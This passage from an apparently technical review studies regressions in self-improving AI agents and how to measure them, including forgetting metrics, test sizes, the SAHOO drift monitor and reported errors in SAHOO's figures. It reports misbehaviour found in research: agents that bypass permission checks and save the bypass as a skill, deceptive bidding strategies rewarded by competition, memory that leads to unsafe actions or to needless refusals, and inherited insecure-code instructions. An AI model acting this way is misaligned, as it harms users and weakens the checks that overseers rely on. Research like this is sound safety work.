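In the example, coding is the only earlier task, so backward transfer is 63 − 60 = +3 points, an apparent gain.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced a measure of forgetting that starts from the best earlier score:

forgetting on task j at stage k = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), where l runs over the stages before k.

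For coding, this gives an apparent loss of 66 − 63 = 3 points. Chaudhry and colleagues preferred the best earlier score because backward transfer ignores any improvement made after the model first learned a task. In their example, accuracy on the first task goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50%. The loss is 20 points by backward transfer and 30 by forgetting.

Peak-to-final loss is the highest overall score in a run minus the final one:

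L = max S(t) − S(T), where t runs over all versions up to T.

In the example it is zero, because the average never fell. No particular paper seems to have introduced the measure under this name. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the drop between the end of the block in which an agent trains on one family of tasks and the end of the whole sequence.

The same scores therefore show a gain of 3 points, a loss of 3 points or no loss at all. With backward transfer, a gain on one task can also cancel a loss on another. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023), a review, lists several ways of calculating backward transfer, some after every stage and others only at the end.

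Forgetting and peak-to-final loss tend to exaggerate losses because they start from the best of several noisy scores. With 40 coin-flip tasks, an unchanged agent's coding score has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the best of three such scores is about 2.7 points above the average. An agent with no updates would therefore show roughly the same 3 points of forgetting. If calculated only at the end, both measures also miss temporary losses, such as the fall to 58% in version 3. In an experiment with ten self-updates, *DoppelVet* (2026) found that 30.4% of the runs without its safeguards got worse at some point, but only 7.8% were worse at the end.

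Papers also differ in what they mean by "forgetting". In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), a forgetting event occurs when a model gets a training example wrong after getting it right earlier in the same training run. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) warns that this kind of forgetting has little in common with losing an old task while learning a new one.

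### How many tasks and runs a test needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the loss and on how many results change between versions. Kübler and colleagues give a formula for a paired test's chance of detecting a decline. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it implies that a one-sided test needs about

N ≈ 6.2 × f / δ²

tasks, where δ is the true net fall in the success rate and f is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ.

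| Net fall | 10% of results change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 500 | 740 |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 3,100 | 4,600 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,400 | 18,500 |

If results change on 30 of 100 tasks, a test can reliably detect only a net fall of about 14 points or more. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of just 0.29 points when they ran a large model with part of its computation at lower precision, because they had 20,282 questions and only 4.2% of the results changed. Even with that many questions and so few changes, the formula gives only about a 65% chance of detecting the fall if 0.29 points is its true size.

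Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed. If 40 of 100 tasks each have a 50% chance of passing on any run, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard error of 4.5 points. Running each task ten times per version reduces this to 1.4 points. The extra precision applies only to those 100 tasks.

Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening tests by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness added, and found 5,604 that it either always or never answered correctly. Removing those shortened the test by almost half, and the remaining questions still included 86% to 89% of the results that changed in two compressed versions of the model. This is a sensible way to look for a general decline, but it is less suitable for finding regressions, because a loss on a question the model always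 got right is the least likely to be chance. A tester looking for regressions can safely remove only the questions that the earlier version never answers correctly.

### Losses that averages conceal

Suppose 20 of the 100 coding tasks come from users who write in Spanish, and these 20 include all 12 losses and none of the gains. If version 1 solved 15 of them, version 2 solves 3. The success rate for these users has dropped from 75% to 15%, while the overall score has risen by 6 points. The one-sided paired test detects no regression across all 100 tasks, but for the Spanish tasks alone it gives p ≈ 0.0002. A tester who checked 20 groups and tightened the threshold to match would still have caught this.

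Averaging across tasks lets gains on one offset losses on another, but tasks often aren't interchangeable. As Harmon and colleagues put it, remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Averaging across the different orders in which a system might learn has the same problem. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught trading agents one kind of market, then three others, and retested them on the first. The method with the best average result improved on the first market on average, but still got worse in 21.3% of the sequences. Another method, SkillOpt, got worse in 20.8%, less often than an agent that never updated (23.6%), but its losses were much larger. The average loss in its worst tenth of cases was 12.7 points on the study's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agent without updates. A report should therefore give both the frequency of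 losses and the average of the worst ones, as Lin and colleagues do.

Kübler and colleagues offer three tests for a model evaluated on several benchmarks. The pooled test combines all the questions and works best when the decline is spread evenly. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of decline and simulates how often chance would produce a result that strong. Fisher's method, a compromise between them, combines the p-values from each benchmark. The tests can give different results. For one compressed model that lost only 0.11 points overall, the pooled test gave p ≈ 0.21, but the max drop test gave p ≈ 0.014 and Fisher's method p ≈ 0.013, which suggests that the loss was concentrated in one benchmark. However, with 17 model variants and three tests for each, a few results like this could be due to chance.

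Checking groups separately requires many more tasks. If 20% of results change, a tester needs about 125 tasks to detect a 10-point fall in the overall score. Detecting the same fall in any one of ten groups takes about 235 tasks per group, because running ten tests requires a stricter threshold. That is 2,350 tasks in total. Few teams can run enough tasks to check every possible group, so they have to decide before the update which users and abilities to check separately.

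## Regressions observed in capabilities and in safety behaviour

Experiments that retest a system's earlier abilities after later updates regularly find losses, even in systems whose average score has gone up. Further training can damage knowledge held in a model's weights. Editing a prompt shared by all tasks can improve performance on one kind of task and worsen it on another. An agent that stores its lessons separately can still retrieve the wrong one. Researchers have also found agents that became less safe while they got better at their tasks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* treats this loss of safety as a separate question, because a system that forgets a skill doesn't necessarily become less safe.

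### Forgetting in weights

A language model uses largely the same weights for every task. Training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on new examples. If the examples contain no chemistry, nothing discourages changes that make the model worse at chemistry. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. The usual remedies are to mix stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, or to limit changes to the weights that matter most for those tasks.

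The type of training affects how much a model forgets. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lai, Zhao and colleagues that compared two types of training on sequences of tasks. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to copy given answers. A plausible reason is that a model's own attempts are already close to its usual output, so learning from them changes the weights less.

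Models that train on their own output tend to lose rare knowledge first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model writes, and its successor trains only on 1,000 of those texts. The chance that the fact is missing from all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a fact that appears in one text in 100, the chance is about 0.004%. Pu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which rare knowledge also disappears first, and they recommend keeping real examples alongside the generated ones.

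A rising score can hide such a loss. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), Wu, Li and Liu found that a model's accuracy on a single attempt could increase while its solutions became less varied and its performance on other tasks declined.

Retraining a large model after every session would cost too much, so many recent agents leave the weights frozen and update only the harness. That rules out forgetting in the weights, but the agent can still lose abilities that depend on its instructions and notes.

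### Edits to a shared prompt

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* tests three ways of updating a harness around the same frozen model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites a section of strategy advice in the system prompt, which the model reads before every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, memory, skill files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on validation tasks of the current kind. ReasoningBank saves a lesson after each task instead of editing the prompt. For each new task, it shows the model the one lesson whose original task is most similar.

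Each method worked through four streams of 100 to 200 tasks each, divided into blocks of 50 tasks of the same kind. Nobody told the agents when the kind of task changed. After each block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts per task. The table shows the average gain over the starting agent at the end of each stream, in percentage points.

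| Stream | Order of the blocks | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Three different databases | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Incomplete requests, then complete ones | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | Science experiments, online tools, a database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound | Two databases, then both kinds of request | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

These agents mostly improved, but they also lost some of what they had learned. GEPA gained the most on the kind of task it was practising (6.2 points on average) and lost the most on other kinds (4.3 points). That loss combines harm to kinds of task the agent had not reached yet with forgetting of kinds it had finished. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9. The measure of loss includes only falls in score, so random variation inflates it for all three methods.

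The clearest regression occurred in the workflow stream. In the first block, users left out information the agent needed, so it had to ask. In the second, requests were complete and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised the success rate on incomplete requests by 15.5 points in the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. The agent asked for clarification in about 4% to 6% of attempts at the start, 29.8% after the first block and 11.2% after the second. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness went from asking in 60.8% of attempts to 8.5%, and lost 10.2 points. Both methods had replaced a general rule to ask with a general rule not to, when the agent needed a rule about when to ask.

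New advice can also crowd out earlier instructions. In the topic stream, GEPA gained 7.5 points on the first database while all of its advice was about that database. By the end of the stream, material from the first block made up only 40% of the advice, and performance on that database was 2 points below the starting level. In the compound stream, GEPA condensed seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and its 4-point gain on the second database disappeared. However, a smaller share of the prompt doesn't always lead to a loss. In the same stream, material on the first database shrank to 15% of the advice, but the agent kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained on that database.

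An edit can also harm performance on tasks the agent has not yet encountered. After two blocks of database work, the evolved prompts told the agent to explore the data and check its answers interactively. When the researchers then gave it incomplete requests to online tools, it tended to look things up when it should have asked the user. Its success rate was 6.8 points below the starting agent's with GEPA and 4.8 points below with Meta-Harness. An ordinary regression test would miss this because it covers only what the system has already learned.

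Meta-Harness looked stable in the topic and workflow streams mainly because it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Removing its acceptance test increased its losses on other kinds of task from 0.3 to 3.1 points in the topic stream and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the workflow stream. Shuffling the four kinds of task in the compound stream evenly didn't solve the problem either, and reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9.

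The large reversals are much better evidence than the small losses. The unchanged starting agent scored between 77.1% and 79.2% on the same kind of task in different streams, so a fall of a point or two means little, while a fall of 13 points is very unlikely to be noise. The clarification rates each come from 400 attempts, which matches 50 tasks with eight attempts each, so they appear to describe a single evolved agent. Another run could have produced a prompt that kept both rules. In the domain stream, GEPA similarly added new sections to its advice and kept the old ones word for word, although it had no instruction to do so, and it showed no forgetting.

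### Retrieving the wrong lesson

Storing lessons separately should avoid this kind of overwriting, and in the domain stream it did. Once ReasoningBank had stored lessons about one kind of task, it never retrieved a lesson from another domain for that kind of task, and it showed no forgetting. The science, online-tool and database tasks use such different language that a simple similarity measure can distinguish them.

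ReasoningBank can't tell complete requests from incomplete ones. It compares tasks by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match, where 1 is a perfect match. The closest match averaged about 0.84, whether the stored task was of the same kind or the opposite kind. By the end of the workflow stream, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from a complete request for 52% of incomplete ones, about what random selection from two equal sets would produce. The gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5, although the useful lessons were still in memory.

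ReasoningBank also inserts the closest lesson it has, however poor the match. An agent that has practised only on databases will therefore get database advice on its first request to an online tool. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent some of these errors, but not the confusion between complete and incomplete requests.

As an agent saves more skills, meaning procedures for later tasks, it becomes more likely to retrieve the wrong one. Suppose each irrelevant skill has a 1% chance of looking more suitable than the right one, independently of the others. With ten irrelevant skills, the agent finds the right one 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, but with 100 this falls to 37%. Real libraries are less simple, because similar skills tend to cause the same mistakes, but the calculation shows how an agent can get worse even when no single skill is wrong. Pu and colleagues describe this kind of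 skill-library drift, in which accumulated skills impair retrieval and performance.

Skills can also stop suiting the model that uses them. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026), which Pu and colleagues cite, Feng, Wang and colleagues describe models that train alongside a particular set of skills and come to depend on it. Changing the skills afterwards can lower performance, even if the model stays the same. A team should therefore test a skill with the model that will use it, and again when either changes.

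Longer instructions are not always worse. In the trading experiments by Lin and colleagues, every method for evolving skills produced longer skill documents as updates accumulated. SkillOpt improved steadily with the shortest documents, but SkillBoost had the best final results with longer ones. Some of the other methods produced longer documents but gained little or nothing.

### Trading agents after five updates

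EvoPathBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, tracks one ability at a time through five updates. It has 1,800 streams of simulated trading tasks, based partly on real price records from the Binance exchange. Each stream focuses on one of six situations, such as a steady trend, a sudden shock or strict limits on risk. The model and tools stay fixed while the agent updates its memory or skills. The researchers test a frozen copy of the agent before the first update and after each later one, and compare its results with those of an agent that never updates.

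The streams come in three kinds. Accumulation streams give the agent five tasks of the same kind and test whether the lessons carry over to new ones. Interference streams give it two tasks of one kind and then three of other kinds, to see whether it remembers the first. Reversal streams change a relationship in the market after the third task, so that a rule the agent has learned no longer holds. The table shows the first two, on the benchmark's own scale:

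| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain under changed conditions | Average loss after other learning | Average loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 1.45 | 12.7 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 5.8 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 4.3 |

SkillOpt's updates helped the agent on tasks like those it had practised, but made it worse when the researchers changed how the market data appeared or which opponents it faced. Across all the tests, six of the nine methods that carried information from one task to the next scored below the agent that never updated. The shortfalls were small, between 0.06 and 0.17, so they may be partly noise, but these methods used extra computation without a clear benefit.

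The losses after other learning are harder to interpret. Even the agent without updates "lost" 0.93 on average, because its results varied from test to test. SkillX lost much less, but it had also learned little, so it had little to forget. SkillBoost is a better example of retention, because it gained the most and still lost less than the agent without updates. SkillOpt is the clearest case of forgetting, because its losses were unusually large.

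None of the methods reliably learned to replace an outdated rule. The method that saved a rule after each task had the highest average gain two tasks after the change, at 0.72, but no result in the reversal streams remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. This doesn't show that agents cannot revise their rules, since two tasks may be too few to learn the new rule, or the effect may be too small for the test to detect.

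A further experiment traced some of the harm to how updates were chosen. With a permissive acceptance rule, 12.4% of decisions kept an update that made the agent worse on unseen tasks. Adding checks for improvement and regression halved this to 6.2%, but the stricter rule passed over a better candidate in 16.5% of decisions. Under either rule, validation scores agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. The checks seem to have reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by identifying the good ones.

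All of these tasks are simulated trades, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to other work, but the unevenness probably does. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long streams of related tasks, also finds that lasting updates do not necessarily improve later performance and their benefits vary between domains and streams.

### Changes in safety behaviour

An update can make an agent less safe without teaching it anything harmful. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that fixes a fault by bypassing a permission check. The harm ends with that task if the agent discards the fix, but if it gets a high score and saves the fix as a general repair skill, it may bypass permissions in later projects too. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a memory that is acceptable in one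 context can become dangerous when an agent reuses it more widely.

#### Stored experience and refusal

The best-controlled example concerns ordinary memories of past work. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026) with a web-browsing agent that ran on GPT-4o for 106 steps. Only the stored memories varied, not the model's weights or the tests. The agent was more likely to take unsafe actions when it had memories of harmless tasks it had carried out. Memories of refusals made unsafe actions less likely but led the agent to refuse more legitimate requests.

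A plausible explanation is that the agent treats its memories as examples to follow. A memory full of completed tasks contains many examples of carrying out requests and none of refusing them, even if every task was harmless. Adding refusals to the memory makes the agent more likely to refuse, but doesn't teach it which requests to refuse.

The experiment is strong evidence that memory caused the change, because nothing else differed. But it used one model, and Pu and colleagues report the direction of the effects but not their size.

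Memory can also make an agent too agreeable. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues found that personal agents that saved their users' claims were more likely to go along with those claims in later conversations. The agents had stored the claims as background knowledge, so users no longer had to repeat them.

#### Other kinds of update

Ordinary training can weaken refusals too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B on harmless data for a single pass. The models then complied with more of 330 test prompts from 11 prohibited categories than they had before the training. This is good evidence about a single update to two fairly old models, but it doesn't establish that safety keeps declining over a series of updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* draws the same distinction for related training experiments.

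*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the system, examining changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. It introduces the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. According to Pu and colleagues, it found declines in safety in selected cases of all four kinds of change. A team that protected only the model's weights would therefore leave the memory, tools and workflow exposed. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how often these declines happen.

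In SEABench, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared paired runs to separate the effect of self-improvement from faults the assistant already had. The evolving harnesses got better at their tasks but later produced safety failures. Das and colleagues deliberately put the agents under stress, so the failures don't show how the agents would behave in ordinary use.

Competition can directly reward bad behaviour. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their strategies in a simulated bidding market, and deceptive strategies did better and carried over to other settings. This differs from memory interfering with refusals because deception raised the agents' scores. Measuring the same score more accurately would only select deceptive agents more efficiently.

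Repeated training on generated data can affect some groups more than others. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system that classified faces by gender trained on its predecessors' output for ten generations, and the gaps in accuracy between racial and age groups widened. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained on news text over three updates, and its left- or right-leaning bias grew more with generated data than with real data. Both versions used the same starting model and amount of data, so the source of the data probably explains the difference.

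Updates can also improve safety if the loop selects for it. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, which accepts the version with the largest safety gain only if it still follows instructions and answers harmless requests well enough. The loop starts from an already trained model and measures later versions against it. The researchers took four models through one to three accepted rounds and tested them on familiar and new attack methods. A few rounds can't establish long-term safety, but the example suggests that self-improvement doesn't inevitably cause these declines.

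#### Insecure habits in later versions

A self-improving system can retain a bad practice after it stops training on the tasks that introduced it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran the Hyperagents system on a deliberately contaminated coding benchmark. The part of the system that edits the agent wrote an insecure practice into its lasting instructions, which later versions inherited. Those versions wrote insecure code for ordinary, unseen tasks, and continued to do so after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark.

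The researchers traced the fault to an instruction that passed from one version to the next. Finding the same fault in several versions would not have been enough to show that they inherited it, because they might all have learned it from the same underlying model. The clean benchmark probably failed to remove the fault because insecure code can still pass tests of whether it works. Further improvement removes a fault only if the evaluation penalises it. Longer runs are needed to find out how well teams can undo such damage.

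### How often these losses happen

None of these experiments measures how often regressions occur in systems that people use. Roesner and Kohno introduced the contamination themselves, and nobody knows how many ordinary benchmarks contain material that would have a similar effect. The tests of shared prompts used one recent model, the study of refusals used a much older one, and the trading tasks took place in a simulated market. Pu and colleagues conclude that researchers have shown that these failures occur in the settings they tested, but don't yet know how often.

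A stress test alone can't show how many people a safety regression will affect. Suppose an assistant acts unsafely in 10% of difficult test situations before a series of updates and in 20% afterwards. If one in every 1,000 real tasks resembles those situations, the expected number of unsafe actions in 100,000 tasks rises from 10 to 20. If one in ten does, it rises from 1,000 to 2,000. The test shows that the risk has doubled, but the team also needs to know how often its users create such situations.

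## Stability over many updates

Many of the experiments above covered only a few updates, but a system in regular use may go through hundreds. Long-horizon stability means that a self-improving system keeps meeting its stated requirements throughout a declared horizon, which can be a number of updates or a length of use. The system's score doesn't have to keep rising, but a system that starts leaking customers' data is unstable even if it gains 20 points.

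A single safe update is weak evidence of stability. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious loss in 100 updates is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

although any one update will almost certainly be safe. To keep the chance over 100 updates below 5%, the risk per update would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The error budgets described earlier limit false acceptances over a whole run, but they cover only what the acceptance test measures.

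Length of use matters as well as the number of updates. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents over weeks of replayed events, describes an agent running on Claude Haiku that had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week, long enough to pass a one-week test, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the remaining digests on the final day.

### When the risks are not independent

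Updates build on one another, so their risks are rarely independent. Without independence, an average risk of 1% per update doesn't determine the chance of at least one loss in 100 updates. That chance is only 1% if 1% of runs have a loss at every update and the rest never do, but it is 100% if every run has exactly one loss at an unpredictable point.

The general calculation uses the hazard, hₜ, which is the chance of a first serious loss at update t if none has occurred before. Then

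chance of no serious loss in n updates = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Short tests underestimate long-run risk when the hazard, the chance of failure at each update, rises over time. If the hazard is 0.02% at the first update and grows by 0.02 percentage points with each later one, the total risk over the first ten updates is about 1.1%. Extrapolating at a constant rate would give about 10% for 100 updates, but the actual risk would be about 64%.

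The hazard probably does rise over time in some systems, because an early error can persist and cause problems later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared about 18% of the way through a run, long before the visible failure. Each run was a single task, not a series of updates, but *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes late failures in repeated self-training too. A model that learned from its own outputs first improved on its target measure and then collapsed, even though its task did not change.

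A system can also get worse while every update passes its acceptance test. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but so slowly that it fails a timed test on all of them. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one task, but leaves it unable to solve another that it was already failing for being too slow. After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that such sequences exist for any even number of tasks, but the proof does not show how often they occur.

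A falling hazard can also mislead, because the average risk among surviving systems drops as fragile ones fail, even if no system becomes safer. Suppose 10% of systems have a 10% risk of failure at every update and the other 90% have none. The average risk starts at 1%. After 20 updates, most of the fragile systems have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.13%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for failures during long tasks and shows how repeated runs can help to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk.

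The same idea works for updates if a team repeats the whole improvement loop from the same starting system. In this example, about 90% of runs survive 100 updates. If all systems were alike and their hazard really fell, two independent runs from one starting system would both survive 81% of the time. With the mixture of fragile and sound systems, both would survive about 90% of the time. Real data may be less clear. When Zhao applied the method to METR's data on long tasks, the evidence for a rising hazard depended on the data release and on how METR had obtained the human task times.

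### How SAHOO measures drift and regression

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that monitors a self-improvement loop with three numbers and stops the loop when any of them passes a limit.

The first is the Goal Drift Index (GDI), which measures how far the current answer has moved from the system's first answer to the same task. It has four components, two of which use embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The table's last column gives values for an invented example.

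| Component | Measurement | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | (1 − cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings) / 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Lexical | Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies: 0 if identical, 1 if they share no words | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Structural | Average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, each capped at 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
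| Distributional | Wasserstein distance: how far the embeddings of recent answers must move to match the original ones | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The index is the weighted sum:

GDI = 0.38 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.21 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.40 ≈ 0.29.

The limit is 0.44, so the loop would continue. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the limit using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. Measuring from the first answer catches slow drift, as does comparing with a fixed earlier version.

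The second number is the constraint preservation score, the fraction of stated constraints that an answer satisfies, so an answer that meets four of five scores 0.8. A formatting fault lowers the score as much as a fabricated fact does. Only a score of zero is certain to stop the loop. If the loop continues, the next prompt lists the violations and instructs the model to fix them.

The third is the regression risk. If Q_c is the quality score at cycle c, Q_max is the best earlier score and δ is the largest acceptable fall, then

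R_c = P(Q_c < Q_max − δ, given the earlier scores).

To estimate it, Sahoo and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores so far and use it to predict the next score, Q̂. They take the standard deviation of the scores, σ, as the volatility. Then

R ≈ Φ[(Q_max − δ − Q̂) / σ],

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the line slopes downwards by more than a set amount, they add a penalty proportional to the slope, up to a total risk of 1.

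For example, take five scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70, with δ = 0.05. The fitted line rises by 0.02 per cycle and predicts 0.76 for the next one. The best score is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so

R ≈ Φ[(0.80 − 0.05 − 0.76) / 0.071] ≈ Φ(−0.14) ≈ 44%.

There is no penalty because the line slopes upwards.

This estimate has two weaknesses. It counts steady progress as volatility, because σ measures the spread of the scores and not their distance from the trend line. A system that scores 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 gets a regression risk of 17%, although each score is 0.10 higher than the last. Like the measures of forgetting described earlier, the estimate also doesn't account for luck in the best score. If an unchanged system's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten will be about 0.077 above the average, and the estimated risk of falling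 0.05 below that best is about 70%.

R_c also covers only one cycle ahead. For longer horizons, Sahoo and colleagues calculate the chance that every cycle brings an improvement. If each cycle has a 60% chance of improvement, the chance of ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But stability doesn't require uninterrupted improvement, and the calculation assumes that the changes are independent.

### The SAHOO experiment

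Sahoo and colleagues tested the framework with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks, 63 each from HumanEval (programming), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each task could go through up to 20 cycles. A run was also supposed to end if its score changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or if one of the monitored numbers passed its limit.

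| | Programming | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first score | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.689 |
| Average final score | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.805 |
| Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Constraint preservation score | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The scores rose by 12.3, 2.6 and 11.6 points. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards let a system improve while staying aligned, meaning that it keeps pursuing its intended goals.

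The experiment is poor evidence for that conclusion. In each cycle, the model receives feedback on its last answer and writes another. Sahoo and colleagues call the result an improved model, but they don't describe retraining its weights or carrying anything over from one task to the next. The experiment therefore tests self-refinement in 189 separate runs of at most 20 cycles, not one system over thousands of updates. The feedback also depends on a quality score that uses the reference answer. A model told that its answer was wrong can score higher on its next attempt without getting better at the task.

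Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the loop without monitoring or constraints either. They expect that it would drift more, but they didn't test this, and the model might have stayed below the drift limit anyway.

Distance from the first answer isn't the same as misalignment. If the model changes the final number in a correct solution from 42 to 24, the index barely moves because almost all of the text stays the same. If it replaces a faulty program with a correct one, the index may rise sharply. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect problems already present in the starting model.

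In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs and extended one run to 101 iterations. The prompts continued to express honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in the longest run. This is evidence that the wording is stable, but Stroganov notes that it concerns the text of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. One long run is also not enough to estimate how often prompts drift over 100 iterations.

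Several of the figures in *SAHOO* also conflict:

- Sahoo and colleagues report that 27.5% of tasks converged, and elsewhere that 91.5% did. The count they give both times, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure.
- They attribute 117 of 170 regression events to a single task, which could have at most 20 cycles. Counting every pair of cycles in which the later one scored lower could produce 117, but then their regression rate per cycle would make no sense.
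- They report that the regression rate falls to 0.7% without that task. The remaining 53 events in 3,760 cycles would be 1.4%.
- The total of 3,780 cycles assumes that every task ran for all 20, although most tasks supposedly converged after about eight or nine and should then have stopped.
- They define a ratio of quality gain to drift and report an average of 0.60 for truthfulness. Dividing the average gain by the average drift gives 0.07. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

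These contradictions make the reported stability rates unusable until someone recalculates them from the original logs. The definition of regression risk is still useful because it specifies both the comparison and the margin. A team could estimate this risk more directly by repeating the loop many times from the same starting point, running fresh tests on both the next version and the best earlier one, and counting how often the next version falls more than δ below the earlier one.

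### Measuring failures over a whole run

Pu and colleagues recommend counting failures directly over a declared horizon. Their measures include the time to the first critical failure, the cumulative number of violations, and the share of runs with any critical failure. As with intended trade-offs, a team has to define a critical failure before the test.

No single measure of violations is sufficient. Suppose ten runs of System A produce 30 violations, all in the same run, while ten runs of System B produce three violations each. The totals are equal, but the share of runs with a violation is 10% for System A and 100% for System B. System A probably has a rare fault that can escalate, while System B has a common fault that stays contained.

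Runs that stop early need special treatment. Suppose a team plans ten runs of 50 updates. Two fail at update 10, three run out of money after update 20, one fails at update 30, and four finish without a failure. Counting the three unfinished runs as safe gives a failure rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 43%. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as the team observed it. Eight of ten runs survived update 10. Five were still running at update 30, and four of those survived it, so the estimated chance of surviving all 50 updates is

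8/10 × 4/5 = 64%,

which means a failure rate of 36%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to compare when agents first take a particular action within 20 steps.

The method assumes that the unfinished runs were no more likely to fail later than the ones that continued. That is reasonable if the runs stopped because the money ran out, but not if someone stopped them because they looked unstable. A framework like SAHOO halts runs with a high regression risk, so a report should give the reason for every early stop.

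A convincing test also needs many runs. If ten runs of 100 updates all finish without a critical failure, the true failure rate per run could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 5%, a team would need 59 runs without a failure. Few teams can afford that many runs of an expensive system, so they have to make a weaker claim or test fewer updates per run.

#### The joint criterion

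The joint criterion described earlier is the strictest of these measures, since a run passes only if it meets every mandatory requirement at every scheduled check. Separate pass rates can't replace it because they don't show whether failures occur in the same runs. If a system meets each of three requirements in 90% of its runs, it could meet all three in anywhere from 70% to 90% of them. A team therefore has to test all the requirements on the same sequence of versions. Pu and colleagues found that existing studies often measure usefulness and safety under different conditions, and they recommend marking incomplete joint assessments as "not evaluated".

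Measurement errors also accumulate. If eight requirements are each checked ten times, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that meets every requirement would still fail the joint criterion about 98% of the time. Pu and colleagues therefore call for controlling uncertainty across all requirements and versions together. Dividing an error budget equally, as described earlier, is a simple way to do this.

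The criterion also depends on which versions a team checks. If a team checks only versions 5 and 10, it can miss a data leak in version 7 that a later update happens to fix. The criterion does not distinguish a run that recovers quickly from one that never recovers, so a team should report recovery separately.

### Reversing an update

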